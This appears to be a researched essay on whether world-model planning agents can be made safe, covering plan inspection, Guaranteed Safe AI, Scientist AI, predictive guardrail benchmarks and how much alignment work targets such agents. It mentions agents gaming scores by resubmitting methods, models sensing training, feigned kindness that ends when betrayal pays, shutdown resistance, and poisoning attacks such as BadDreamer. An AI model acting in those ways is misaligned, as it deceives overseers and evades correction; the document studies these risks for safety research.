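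## Can a world model make AI safer?

If a planner can find harmful plans that a language model fails to recognise, developers need another way to catch them. One option might be to examine the world model's predictions before the agent acts.

### Reading a plan before the agent acts

The 2022 post *Safety Implications of LeCun’s path to machine intelligence* argues that inspection could make LeCun's agent safer. The agent picks a plan because its world model predicts that the plan will end in a low-cost state, so an engineer can locate the reason for every planned action. If researchers learned to read the latent states, a checker could search the predicted states for catastrophes and block any plan that leads to one. In the greenhouse, it could reject any plan that puts a worker in front of a heater at full power.

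The checker would have to work fast, because approving a plan for an agent that replans after every action means approving only the first step. At V-JEPA 2's 16 seconds per action, the checker would face 5,400 plans a day, so a program would have to do most of the checking. According to the post, good checks would probably be expensive. It uses a rule of thumb from computing that each extra nine of reliability costs ten times as much, so going from 99% to 99.99% would cost 100 times as much. Safety would then depend heavily on whether everyone who deploys such agents is willing to pay for the checks.

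Commenters raised two main objections. One was that the latent state is still "a big old pile of vectors", no easier to interpret than any other network's. The post's author replied that decoding a predicted state should be easier than working out a policy network's goal. The probing studies described earlier partly support both sides, since researchers have recovered speed and position from latent states but have not yet shown that they can recover harm or distress.

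The other objection is that the modules may not stay separate. If developers train the whole agent together, training may push the world model towards predictions that help the agent reach a low cost, whether or not they are true. A checker would then be reading part of the agent's decision-making instead of a forecast. MuZero comes close to this by design, because its hidden state only has to support predictions of reward, value and policy. LeWorldModel's predictor learns only to predict, so it is a better candidate for inspection. The post acknowledges that the advantage depends on keeping the model and the actor apart during training, and notes that LeCun assumes this without defending it. Training the parts separately would help, but the configurator has to learn to adjust the other modules, so some joint training seems likely.

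### Proving a limit on harm

Even a readable plan protects people only if the checker recognises the danger in it. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) argues for a mathematical guarantee instead. This approach needs three components.

- The world model describes how the AI's outputs affect the world, including what nobody is sure about.
- The safety specification states mathematically which effects are acceptable.
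- The verifier produces a proof that the AI meets the specification within the world model, or an upper limit on the chance that it doesn't.

The AI itself can remain uninterpretable, and the world model doesn't have to be the one it plans with. Unlike an open-ended reward, a specification must be something a system can satisfy completely, after which searching harder has no further benefit.

For the greenhouse, the specification might be that the chance of dangerous fumes reaching a worker stays below one in a million per night. Nobody can predict exactly where a worker will go, so the model could list every movement the worker might make, and the verifier would check each heating plan against all of them. This keeps the model readable but can make the system very cautious. If the list includes a worker hanging a coat over the vent, perhaps no heating plan will pass.

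Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models from level 0 to level 5 by how much safety they would provide. A trained black-box simulator is at level 1, and today's JEPAs would belong there. At level 3, human experts have fully audited the model, and at level 4, someone has proved that it is a sound simplification of the laws of physics. They also rank specifications, from level 0 to level 7. Written principles that a black-box AI interprets are at level 2, and formal rules that use neural networks to recognise things such as people are at level 4. A level 7 specification would cover everything people might want in every context.

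They think testing alone can't give enough confidence, because testers may miss a serious fault. They compare AI with bridges. In the 1870s, about a quarter of bridges collapsed within a decade, and better theory later cut that rate to under 0.4%.

#### What a wrong model does to the guarantee

A proof about a model applies to the world only as far as the model is right. Let δ be the chance of breaking the specification if the model is right, ε the chance that the model is wrong in a way that matters, and σ the chance of a harm that the specification leaves out. Then

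chance of harm ≤ δ + ε + σ.

If the proof gives δ = 0.000001, the model has a 1% chance of being wrong, and the specification is complete, the limit is 1.0001%. Reducing δ to one in a billion would still leave the limit at about 1%, so improving the world model would help more.

The chance of an error also grows with time. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple case in which the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. If a proof covers n steps, the system should meet its specification with probability at least

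(1 − ε)ⁿ.

For a greenhouse agent that acts once an hour for twelve hours a night, this gives the following.

| Chance the model is wrong in any hour | Guaranteed chance of meeting the specification for one night | For 30 nights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 98.8% | 69.8% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99.9% | 96.5% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.99% | 99.6% |

These are minimum figures, since a wrong prediction often does no damage. But ε has to be the error rate in the situations the agent brings about. A planner tends to choose plans that its model overrates, so an error rate measured on ordinary nights could be far too low, especially if the verifier uses the same model as the planner. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026), a research agenda, proposes that agents learn, alongside their predictive model, a symbolic one that a program can verify. It cites work in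 which researchers could measure the error that such a simplification introduces, so at least part of the guess could be replaced with a measurement.

One objection is that the world is too complicated to model this well. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that any safety method makes assumptions about the world, and a world model makes them explicit. They add that an AI able to carry out elaborate, dangerous plans would show that accurate models are possible. This second reply seems too optimistic, because an agent only has to predict one route to its goal, while a verifier has to cover everything that could go wrong along the way. Even a perfect model of physics would not be enough to tell whether a molecule is toxic, as they acknowledge, because toxicity also depends on facts about human cells.

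### What Safeguarded AI has delivered

David "davidad" Dalrymple set out to build such a system at ARIA, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, which gave the Safeguarded AI programme £59 million. In early 2024, the plan was to show AI working in safety-critical industries behind a "gatekeeper" that would let through only outputs that met a proven standard. Success was meant to persuade governments that powerful AI should run only this way.

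The programme has since changed direction. In late 2025 it cancelled an £18 million project to develop the machine learning for the gatekeeper. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that he expected ordinary frontier models to gain many of the needed abilities soon anyway. ARIA then dropped its planned second call for applications in physical industries. In May 2026 the programme's new director, Nora Ammann, set out a revised plan in *Safeguarded AI*. She moved the £18 million into software tools and made cybersecurity the first application. She also judged that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely.

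By December 2026 the programme had funded 22 theory projects and was building an open-source toolkit that lets AI agents write and check proofs. The programme had also committed £22 million to eight projects that will test whether AI can help prove that real software and hardware are secure, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*. One of the earlier teams had interviewed more than 80 people in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of those chains. ARIA does not appear to have demonstrated a gatekeeper controlling a physical system.

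The move to software makes sense given the bound above, because people define how a programming language and a processor should behave, so ε can be very small. Ammann also points to a precedent, an earlier American defence programme in which formally verified software withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a manned helicopter. But success with verified software gives little evidence about whether anyone can model a worker, a greenhouse or an economy well enough for a proof to be useful. The current programme ends in late 2027, and that harder question remains mostly untested.

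### A predictor without goals

Yoshua Bengio, one of Dalrymple's co-authors, thinks the main danger comes from combining good predictions with goals. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), he and others proposed Scientist AI, a system that explains and predicts but has no goals. It could do research or estimate how risky another system's action would be. His nonprofit, LawZero, is developing the idea.

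*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a predictor that, unlike a JEPA, would learn from text. A program would first label the text to show who claimed what. If a forum user wrote that a gas heater is safe with the vent closed, the training data would record that this person made the claim on a certain date. The claim itself would be a separate statement, and the predictor would estimate the probability that it is true. The predictor could therefore learn that people boast and lie without learning to boast or lie itself.

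The predictor would be designed to match the probabilities that ideal Bayesian reasoning would give from the same data. It could output a probability directly, or average over possible explanations generated by a second network. For a mathematical conjecture, an explanation might be a proof sketch.

The predictor's training has to be "consequence-invariant", meaning that what happens after someone uses a prediction never affects which predictor the training produces. Ordinary reinforcement learning on results breaks this rule, and so would a company that released several versions and kept the one its customers liked best.

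To check another system's action, the predictor would estimate the chance of harm if the action goes ahead and if it doesn't. With p as the first chance and q as the second, the guardrail blocks the action if

log(p / (1 − p)) − log(q / (1 − q)) > α,

where α is a threshold set by the designers. Suppose turning the heater to full raises the chance of burning a worker from 1% to 2%. The difference is 0.70, so a threshold of 0.5 would block it. An increase from 0.01% to 0.02% gives 0.69, so the same threshold would block that too, although the added risk is a hundred times smaller. The rule responds to relative risk, and designers would have to choose the threshold with that in mind.

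#### The argument that a dangerous predictor is unlikely

Bengio and colleagues argue that a predictor could cause serious harm on purpose only by underestimating danger in a coordinated way across many questions. Few possible predictors do this, and training never rewards it. Suppose a disaster requires 20 matching errors, each with a one in ten chance of arising by accident. The chance of all 20 is 10⁻²⁰ if the errors are independent, but it might be as high as one in ten if one flaw could cause them all. The argument therefore depends on their assumption that training doesn't favour such linked errors, even by accident.

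One theorem bounds the chance of getting a dangerous predictor under stated conditions. The bound covers hidden goals in the predictor but not misuse or unintended errors. It also measures danger by ideal probabilities, which come from the same data the predictor learns from. If nothing in that data showed that closed vents can kill, the predictor could satisfy the theorem and still rate a fatal plan as safe.

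LawZero's results so far are mainly theoretical. The safety case lists requirements for the program that labels claims, but doesn't supply such a program. LawZero's *Research* includes an experiment on existing language models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. The researchers disturbed a model's internal activity at one sentence and asked it to identify the sentence, and the models often answered perfectly. Since some training methods cause similar disturbances, a model might be able to tell when it is being trained. This is a useful warning about current models, but the experiment didn't test Scientist AI. As of late November 2026, LawZero does not appear to have published results from a trained version of Scientist AI.

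#### Predictions that change the world

People act on predictions, so a predictor without goals can still have large effects. Suppose it publishes the chance that a bank will fail. If it forecasts 5%, customers leave their money in and the bank survives. If it forecasts 95%, they withdraw their money and the bank fails. Either forecast would prove accurate, so a system scored on the accuracy of its published forecasts could learn to favour whichever outcome is easier to predict.

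Training on a fixed set of data removes that incentive. The 2025 proposal also suggests restricting the system to counterfactual questions, such as whether the bank would fail if nobody saw the forecast. That question has one answer, which doesn't depend on what the system says. Publishing the answer might still start a run on the bank, but the system wouldn't have chosen it for that purpose. The people who publish forecasts would have to consider the effects of publishing them.

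#### From predictor to agent

A short program can turn a good predictor into an agent. It could generate 10,000 plans, use the predictor to estimate how likely each is to achieve a goal, and carry out the most likely one. The greenhouse agent uses the same planning cycle with a different world model.

Bengio and colleagues accept that their guarantees don't prevent this use. When a task needs an agent, they would put the goal-seeking in separate code that people can audit, and use the predictor as its guardrail. In their overview, *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) divide agency into intelligence, goals and the ability to act, and aim to build only the first. The separate code would supply the goals and the ability to act, so the system's safety would depend on that code and the guardrail.

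An agent built around such a predictor would also lack the initial tendency toward human values that language models get from imitating people. But Bengio considers imitation dangerous because a model that imitates people may also copy their drive to survive.

### Do forecasts make agents safer in practice?

The best evidence so far comes from language-model agents. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested four agents on two benchmarks. One simulates office work with rules about permissions and private information, and the other simulates household tasks such as cleaning a fan. The world model was a language model, by default the same one the agent used, which read a proposed action and predicted what might go wrong.

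Each agent worked under three conditions: without forecasts, with forecasts it could request but was free to ignore, and with a compulsory check that could block an action until the agent revised it. The office score, out of 100, measures how well the agent followed the rules. The household figure is the percentage of tasks the agent completed with confirmed safety.

| Agent | Office: none | Office: optional | Office: compulsory | Household: none | Household: optional | Household: compulsory |
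|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 | 73.4 | 85.1 | 23.0 | 24.2 | 22.4 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 | 70.1 | 72.2 | 20.4 | 20.0 | 33.0 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 | 62.5 | 74.5 | 28.3 | 28.9 | 21.2 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 | 75.1 | 78.3 | 27.5 | 22.0 | 26.0 |

Compulsory checks raised all four office scores by 3 to 10 points, but clearly helped only Gemini in the household tasks. With the checks, agents used about six times as many tokens in the office tasks and three times as many in the household tasks, and GLM completed noticeably less of its office work.

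Small differences in the table mean little, because the three office scores that Zhao and colleagues report for Qwen without forecasts range from 76.8 to 78.8. Qwen's drop with optional forecasts is more convincing, because it also occurred when Gemini or DeepSeek made the forecasts.

When forecasts were optional, agents requested them in at most 16% of household tasks, so the forecasts had little chance to help there. Agents requested them in 25% to 47% of office tasks and then usually changed their next action, but by the study's count the forecasts turned an unsafe action into a safe one in at most 20% of cases. Some agents treated a forecast of zero risk as permission to proceed without further checks.

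The forecasts were often unreliable. In recorded tasks, several models had fairly high accuracy but missed many of the risky actions. If 5 actions in 100 are dangerous, for example, a model that calls everything safe is right 95% of the time but catches none of the dangerous ones. The models also generally did worse at predicting risks several actions ahead, where people most need a forecast, since a person or a simple rule can often judge the next step.

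Better predictions of the next step might not help much. The researchers also ran each of Qwen's proposed office actions in a separate copy of the environment and gave the agent the actual result. Its safety score was 84.7, about the same as the 85.1 it got with predictions, and it completed less of its work. Much of the benefit remained even when the explanations contained no useful information. The compulsory check seems to help partly by making the agent stop and revise, whatever the forecast contains.

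None of these agents searched through thousands of plans, and none of the world models worked in latent states. A planner that scores every plan by its predicted harm can't ignore a forecast the way Qwen could. SafeDreamer's low rate of violations shows that this kind of scoring can work when a simulator reports every hazard correctly. But it would also make the planner more sensitive to errors in the forecast.

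### What each benefit depends on

| Use of prediction | Accurate model | Correct specification | Prediction kept separate from goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspecting plans | Essential, and the states must be readable | The checker must know what counts as danger | Essential, or the predictions may serve the plan |
| Guaranteed Safe AI | Essential, since its errors add directly to the bound | Essential, since the proof covers nothing else | Matters for the verifier's model; the AI can have goals |
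| Scientist AI | Needed for useful warnings | Needed to define harm for the guardrail | Essential, since the safety argument rests on it |
| Predictive guardrails | Needed, especially for later risks | Needed to recognise a violation | Not tested |

Developers can check accuracy by comparing predictions with what happens, at least for risks they can let happen in a simulator. They can check part of the separation by reading the training code to see what it rewards. The specification is harder to check, because even perfect predictions of fumes would not reveal that the designers forgot to forbid them.

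## How much alignment work covers these systems?

Designers still have to give a planning agent the right objective, however well it predicts the world. The alignment field would be ready for such agents if it could pass five tests.

- A developer can follow a stated method for specifying the agent's objective.
- Someone can detect that a trained agent has the wrong goal before it acts on that goal.
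- Evaluations suit agents that search through plans and keep learning after release.
- The evidence for these methods comes from more than toy tasks.
- The companies building such agents have committed to using the methods.

At the end of 2026 the field doesn't fully pass any of them.

### How many people work on the problem

Byrnes estimated in 2025 that more than 90% of alignment researchers focus on language models, but he didn't explain how he reached that figure. He described his own work on reinforcement-learning agents as lonely.

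*AI safety field growth analysis 2025*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, estimated that about 300 people worked full-time on technical AI safety in 2022 and about 600 in 2025. If the 2025 estimate and Byrnes's figure are both right, at most 60 people worked on alignment for anything other than language models, and some of them may have had no interest in world models. A commenter thought the post probably underestimated the field significantly because it left out dozens of organisations that do some safety work. As of December 2026, there appears to be no headcount that separates work on planning agents from work on language models.

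The broadest list of research projects, the *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, doesn't settle whether Byrnes's figure is right either. It organises about 800 links, and its reviewers went through every alignment preprint and Alignment Forum post they could collect for the year, but they spent only about two hours on each entry. The Shallow Review website first divides research agendas into black-box methods, which work from a model's behaviour, and white-box methods, which look inside it, and that division is unrelated to architecture.

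The same project's counts by problem may overstate how much work covers planners. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Orthodox Problems* links 24 agendas to the difficulty of specifying human values and 6 to corrigibility. Both problems matter a great deal for planners, but researchers can study either one entirely in language models, as they did when they tested whether chatbots resist shutdown. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Evals* includes 13 papers on autonomy, but such tests measure whether an AI can complete long tasks by itself, not whether it has the right goal.

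Funders have also tended to favour work on language models. In 2025 Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, offered about $40 million for technical research in 21 areas. One group of areas covered sophisticated misbehaviour in language models, but no area specifically covered agents that plan with a world model, though applicants could have proposed such work under a broader heading. ARIA's £59 million Safeguarded AI programme is a large exception, but it has moved towards securing software.

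Several groups do work on planning agents or on problems that such agents would have.

| Group | What it produces | Published test on an agent with a learned world model |
|---|---|---|
| Steven Byrnes | Theory of rewards that would make an agent care about people | None |
| Thornley, Cullen and colleagues | Training that makes agents neutral about when they shut down | None; they used grid-world agents and language models |
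| ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme | Tools for proving that a system meets a specification | None; software comes first |
| LawZero | A design and safety case for a predictor without goals | None |
| Farquhar and colleagues, Google DeepMind | MONA, which discourages long-term cheating | None; they used simple agents and language models |
| Weidong Huang and colleagues | SafeDreamer, which limits measured harm | Simulated robots |
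| Kazantzidis and colleagues | Rewards learned from human preferences | One driving game |
| Tian and colleagues | A check for plans that exploit the world model | Simulated control tasks |

The groups most concerned with an agent's goals have mostly not tested their ideas on world-model agents. Most groups that do experiment on these agents take the goal as given and try to stop the agent from pursuing it badly. Kazantzidis and colleagues work on the goal itself and test their ideas on a world-model agent, but on a very small problem.

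### What world-model safety research studies

A separate literature on the safety of world models comes mainly from robotics, control and security, so a count of AI safety organisations could easily miss the people who write it. A survey by Wang and colleagues, fourteen researchers mostly based in Beijing, cites 163 works and covers research available up to September 2026. It traces errors through six stages of an agent's operation. In the greenhouse, these would be the thermometer reading, the estimate of the current state, the predicted temperatures, the scoring of plans, the heater's response and the record of the night.

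Many failures in the survey begin with a false picture of the world. A sensor may deliver an old reading, or a robot may forget an obstacle that has passed out of sight. An attacker can also create one. In the BadDreamer attack, researchers added a rider to the opening frames of driving videos but kept the original endings, which had no rider. A world model trained on these videos learned to leave a visible rider out of its predictions.

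Some of this work is useful for alignment. Suppose the greenhouse planner orders full heat with the vent closed, and a safety device opens the vent before fumes build up. If the log records the planner's order but not what the device did, a world model trained on the log will learn that the order is harmless. The log becomes more misleading as the device becomes more reliable. Wang and colleagues warn about such records, although the experiment they cite used them to train a policy, not a world model.

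They also propose a way to tell whether a change in a world model matters for safety. Let G(M) be the safety-relevant comparisons that a model M implies for a set of plans, such as which plans are allowed and which is safest. The decision-critical error between two models is then

DCE(M, M′) = 1 if G(M) ≠ G(M′), and 0 otherwise.

If a retrained greenhouse model predicts every temperature half a degree higher, but the same plans are still allowed and ranked in the same order, the error is 0. If a plan's predicted fumes move from above the limit to below it, the error is 1. For a planner, this measure is more informative than average prediction error. But if the grower never set a fume limit, G contains no comparison about fumes, and the error can be 0 even when both models lead to a fatal plan.

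#### How much of it concerns wrong goals

Wang and colleagues briefly discuss wrong objectives. Their list of five ways a failure can begin includes specification error, in which a hazard is missing from the reward, cost or constraints. This can happen even if every prediction is accurate. They acknowledge that their framework can't resolve an underspecified safety objective. The list has no separate entry for goal misgeneralisation.

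One attack in the survey does give an agent the wrong goal. The attacker changes the rewards in the training records but leaves the states and actions accurate, and the agent learns the behaviour the attacker chose. A designer who writes a bad reward could also give an agent the wrong goal by accident, and a security check would find no tampering.

*The Safety Challenge of World Models for Embodied AI Agents* (Baraldi, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), an earlier review, concentrates even more on physical faults. It examined driving and robotics systems for problems such as cars that appear from nowhere, floating traffic lights and grippers that close too early. Automated judges scored videos from six generators on a scale from 1 to 4, and no generator averaged above 2.7. The review also tested robot controllers, including some that output only actions and wouldn't count as world models under a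 stricter definition. One of these, Octo, put an object on its target in 16% of the example tasks and in none of the tasks with new instructions.

Baraldi and colleagues give reward design one short paragraph, with a good example. RoboGen, which uses a language model to set up robot training, accounts for fragile objects in its overall plan, but its reward for each step measures only how far the object is from its target pose. That reward would not train a robot to put a laptop down gently. Baraldi and colleagues suggest a more sophisticated reward written from language, but the writer could still leave out something important.

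#### Another meaning of "alignment"

Papers on world models also use "alignment" to mean agreement between a model's predictions and its environment. *Aligning Agentic World Models via Knowledgeable Experience Learning* (Ren, Yao and colleagues, 2026) presents WorldMind, a language-model agent for simulated household tasks. WorldMind predicts the result of each action. When a prediction is wrong, it writes itself a rule, for example that it must walk to a shelf before putting something on it. It also saves general advice from successful attempts. With GPT-4.1-mini, WorldMind completed 50.8% of the tasks on one benchmark, compared with 41.6% for a standard agent.

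This makes the agent more competent, whatever its goal is. An agent that is well aligned in this sense would also carry out a harmful instruction more reliably, because it would make fewer mistakes. A search for papers on "world models" and "alignment" would therefore overstate how much work addresses the agent's goals. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety had a similar problem when its search for "alignment" returned papers on sequence indexing, which it had to remove.

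### What the developers have published

AMI Labs states on its homepage that it is building AI systems that "are controllable and safe". This is a design goal and doesn't commit the company to any particular test. Its other three aims are that the systems understand the real world, have persistent memory, and can reason and plan. All four aims closely match a list LeCun (2024) presented in his Harvard lecture, before the company existed. LeCun has co-written relevant research, including work on planners that exploit their world models and on when a latent state contains the truth. But as of December 2026, AMI Labs does not appear to have published a safety policy, a safety evaluation or the name of a safety lead.

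Ineffable Intelligence has disclosed even less. Kahn reports that Junhyuk Oh, who led reinforcement learning on DeepMind's StarCraft-playing system AlphaStar, will run reinforcement learning at the company. Ineffable confirmed its new cofounders but declined to comment further. As of December 2026, it appears to have published no safety policy or evaluation and publicly named no safety lead. Silver has endorsed the statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, so the lack of published plans doesn't show that he is indifferent. The young company may also have internal plans that outsiders can't assess.

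Google DeepMind has published far more, though little of it is specific to world-model agents. Its Frontier Safety Framework, first released in 2024, sets capability levels at which the company should apply stronger safeguards. These levels depend on what a model can do, so they could apply to a planner. Its 2025 paper *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* assumes that the current paradigm of AI development continues. When Google DeepMind announced Genie 3, it limited early access to a small group of academics and creators while it studied the risks. It also developed ASIMOV, a benchmark that tests whether the AI models used to direct robots recognise dangerous situations and instructions. The tests of hybrid systems showed that robot controllers can still fail to act on such knowledge. As of December 2026, Google DeepMind does not appear to have published a test of whether a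 world-model agent has learned the intended goal.

### Grading the field

Researchers have made the most progress on detecting wrong predictions, with some evidence from real machines. Wang and colleagues describe an experiment in which a world model's prediction errors revealed unexpected forces on a flying quadcopter. The same method wouldn't reveal a wrong goal, because a plan that warms only the thermometer instead of the room still works as predicted.

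| Test | Grade | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| A stated way to specify the objective | Partly met | LeCun's cost function has a stated form, and preferences can train a reward for a driving game. Neither supplies the hazards that designers forget, a gap that Wang and colleagues also leave open. |
| A method to detect a wrong goal | Not met | Published probes mostly recover physical quantities, and the monitoring described by Wang and colleagues detects prediction errors. |
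| Evaluations for agents that plan and keep learning | Partly met | Tests exist for separate parts, but Wang and colleagues found none that follows an agent from its internal state through to physical harm and repeated updates. |
| Evidence at more than toy scale | Partly met | Baraldi and colleagues tested large driving models for physical faults. Tests of goals still use small games and simulators. |
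| Developers committed to using the methods | Not met | AMI Labs states an aim without a method, Ineffable appears to have published nothing, and Google DeepMind's framework is general. |

The grade for evaluations is probably too high, because the tests are weakest where continual learning matters most. Wang and colleagues call testing across versions the largest gap at the operational level. Researchers rarely test a world model across a series of updates or check that a hazard they fixed stays fixed. The continual learning studies in the survey measure whether an agent keeps its skills, but an agent could keep all of them and still lose a safe behavior.

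Detection may be the easiest grade to improve, because the first experiments would need only small agents. One team could train twenty planners and give half of them a subtly wrong goal, like the one agents learned by accident in CoinRun. A second team, with access to the networks but not the training records, would then try to identify the faulty planners before any of them acted.

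## Should researchers prepare for a shift or concentrate on language models?

The tests with deliberately faulty planners would need only small agents, but they would also need researchers, and most alignment researchers work on language models. About 600 people work in the field, so moving 30 of them to planning agents would take 5% of the total. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how likely a shift is, how much of today's work would carry over, and whether researchers could catch up after a shift had begun.

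### The case for today's systems

Paul Christiano, who helped to develop training on human preferences, argued in 2016 that the largest part of the field should work on "prosaic AGI". By this he meant human-level AI that needs no new idea about how intelligence works. He put the chance of it at more than 10%, and thought researchers could study its alignment nearly as well before it existed as after. They might guess wrong about the design, but he calculated that knowing it in advance would speed up their work by a factor of at most

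1 / (probability of the most likely design).

If language models have an 80% chance of remaining the leading approach, the factor is 1.25, so researchers who concentrate on them waste a fifth of their effort on average. But if another approach takes the lead and none of their work carries over, they waste all of it.

History since 2016 partly supports each side. Christiano expected prosaic AGI to come from reinforcement learning, but within a few years language models had taken over. According to Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Yann LeCun were still debating in 2019 whether AI could ever learn human values, because the leading systems then learned by trial and error in simulators. So a shift can happen quickly and surprise experts. But training on human preferences, which began with agents that had no language model, survived the last shift and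 became a standard way to train chatbots.

In Google DeepMind's safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) similarly assume that the current way of building AI will stay dominant for the foreseeable future. They expect computing power, data and better algorithms to keep improving it until at least 2030. They saw no mature rival, and any new one would start far behind in expertise and capital. They also think very powerful AI could plausibly arrive by 2030, so they want "anytime" methods, which developers could add to existing training at short notice. That excludes even a good method if it needs ten years of theory first.

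Their "current paradigm" is broader than language models. It covers large-scale learning and search, such as reinforcement learning combined with search at run time, so a planner like MuZero would fit. They accept that if a different paradigm took over, many of their plans would no longer be appropriate and they would have to "fundamentally reconsider" their approach. Since they wrote this, AMI Labs and Ineffable Intelligence have each raised more than $1 billion, which weakens the argument that rivals will lack money but not the argument that rivals are immature.

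Short timelines are another reason to concentrate on language models. Christiano guessed that an hour of alignment work matters perhaps ten times as much if AI arrives within 15 years as if it arrives later, when many more people will have worked on the problem. A solution for language models' successors won't help if language models become dangerous first.

Researchers also get quick feedback from language models, because they can find a fault in a real system, try a fix and test it again. Transformer describes two researchers who have become much more optimistic because of how these models turned out. Adrià Garriga-Alonso quit his AI safety job because he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work. David Dalrymple lowered his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even assuming no further progress on alignment.

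### Leaving the work to automated researchers

Developers might not need to prepare if aligned language models could do the research later. Developers could wait until a new design existed and then have thousands of copies of those models work on aligning it.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tested a first step. They gave agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 one fault of a small language model at a time, such as deception, or sycophancy, which means giving in to a user's mistaken belief. Five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each one read the literature, proposed a training method, trained the model with it for about 30 minutes and received a score. For each benchmark, the score was the share of the possible improvement that the method had achieved:

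(new result − old result) / (perfect result − old result).

The agents had to raise the geometric mean of these shares across three to five benchmarks, so a method scored zero if it left even one benchmark unimproved.

For all ten faults, the top-scoring method also improved the model on a benchmark the agents had not seen. The agents beat the best ideas of 28 experienced safety researchers on all seven faults for which those researchers had made proposals, after an average of 6.4 hours. This comparison favors the agents, because the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing a result, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts. Monitors caught cheating in 2.4% of the attempts, mostly by agents that resubmitted the same method to get a higher score by chance.

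In a separate test, Claude Sonnet 5 chose training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a more capable model. After about 60 hours, the trained model scored 65% on an automated audit of the ten faults, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. So automated researchers can already do useful alignment work on a system somewhat stronger than they are, at least when someone has defined the fault and built a way to measure it.

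A planner with a wrong goal offers neither advantage yet. All the models in the study were language models, and 74% of the methods used training data that the target model had written, which a planner couldn't supply. The agents also relied on earlier research. When Chen and colleagues removed the shared literature review, the improvement on sycophancy fell from 29.4% to 20.7%, though they ran each version only once. A new design would have few papers to review. People who build the first benchmarks for planners and write the first papers would make it easier to hand the work to agents later.

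Other research questions have no good benchmark. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) that automated research could produce a convincing but wrong safety assessment even if no agent tried to sabotage it. People have to judge what an experiment on a weak system implies about a strong one, and their judgment on this is unreliable. If developers train agents to satisfy human reviewers, the errors that remain will tend to be ones that reviewers miss.

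Combining many results adds a further risk, because they may share a false assumption. Suppose ten automated studies all conclude that the next system is safe, and each has a one in ten chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is one in ten billion. If all ten rest on one assumption that has a 5% chance of being false, that chance rises to about 5%. Bowkis and colleagues give the persona selection model as an example of such an assumption. A planner trained without human text would have no characters to select from, so every study that assumed this model could fail at once.

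*Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* calls automating alignment research "a very good plan" but warns against relying on it alone. People will probably still be doing much of the research when the hard problems arrive, and the automated researcher has to be aligned first. Researchers who have never worked on a problem also can't give useful feedback on an automated researcher's attempts to solve it.

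The plan to wait and delegate can at least be tested. Bowkis and colleagues suggest testing agents on finished research too recent for them to have seen. For example, a tester could give an automated researcher the planner that did worse on the Wall task the longer it searched, withhold the paper that explained why, and see whether the researcher finds the fault.

### The case for an early start

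In *Foom & Doom 1*, Steven Byrnes (2025) estimates that more than 95% of people in AI alignment, safety and governance think language models are on a smooth path to superintelligence. He says many accept that the algorithms might change, but answer every other question as if they won't. If he is right, an extra researcher would find many more unstudied problems in planning agents than in language models.

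Byrnes also expects very little warning. He thinks the human brain is evidence of a fairly simple learning algorithm that nobody has found yet. He guesses that once a system using it does anything impressive, superintelligence would be only 0 to 30 person-years of research away. A company with 100 researchers could do 30 person-years of work in less than four months. He guesses that training such a system to human level would take about one consumer gaming processor, so tens of thousands of groups could do it.

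These numbers are guesses, as he acknowledges. The planning agents of 2026 show nothing like such a jump, since the best of them still need a separate model for each small task. A commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* pointed out that developers could combine a new algorithm with language models and far more imitation than human brains use. The mixture would probably work better early on, so progress would be more gradual and leave time to react.

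But preparation can be worthwhile even if Byrnes is wrong about the speed, because alignment research is slow. Eleven years after Nate Soares and colleagues described corrigible agents, researchers have tested only part of a solution, and they haven't tested it on a planner with a learned world model. If researchers waited to start until planners became competitive, they might need another decade.

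The most serious worry is that confidence based on language models might not apply to their successors. Garriga-Alonso is optimistic for two main reasons. Pretraining on human text gives a model a good grasp of human values, and developers can tolerate many failures because each new model needs a lot of capital and improves only gradually on the last. An agent that learned from video or its own experience would lack the first advantage. Developers would also lose the second if Byrnes is right that the new design would be cheap and sudden.

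*Foom & Doom 2* accepts that Claude's good behaviour is evidence about Claude, but explains why it might not be evidence about a planner. Training on human feedback rewards behaviour that looks kind, and can't distinguish lasting kindness from kindness that stops when betrayal becomes advantageous. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 57 of every 100 things a pretrained model might do are lastingly kind, 3 are kind for now and 40 are unkind. Feedback removes the 40 unkind ones, and 95% of what remains is lastingly kind. An agent that hadn't been trained on human text would start with almost none of the 57 lastingly kind ones, so the same feedback would leave mostly the 3 that are kind for now. A tester would see the same kind behaviour in the agent as in the pretrained model after feedback.

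Even the optimists' colleagues caution against reading too much into today's results. Jan Leike, who leads the Alignment Science team at Anthropic, told Transformer that researchers are still doing alignment "on easy mode" because current models aren't really superhuman. His caution also applies to future language models, so it supports more work on hard problems in general, only some of which has to involve planners.

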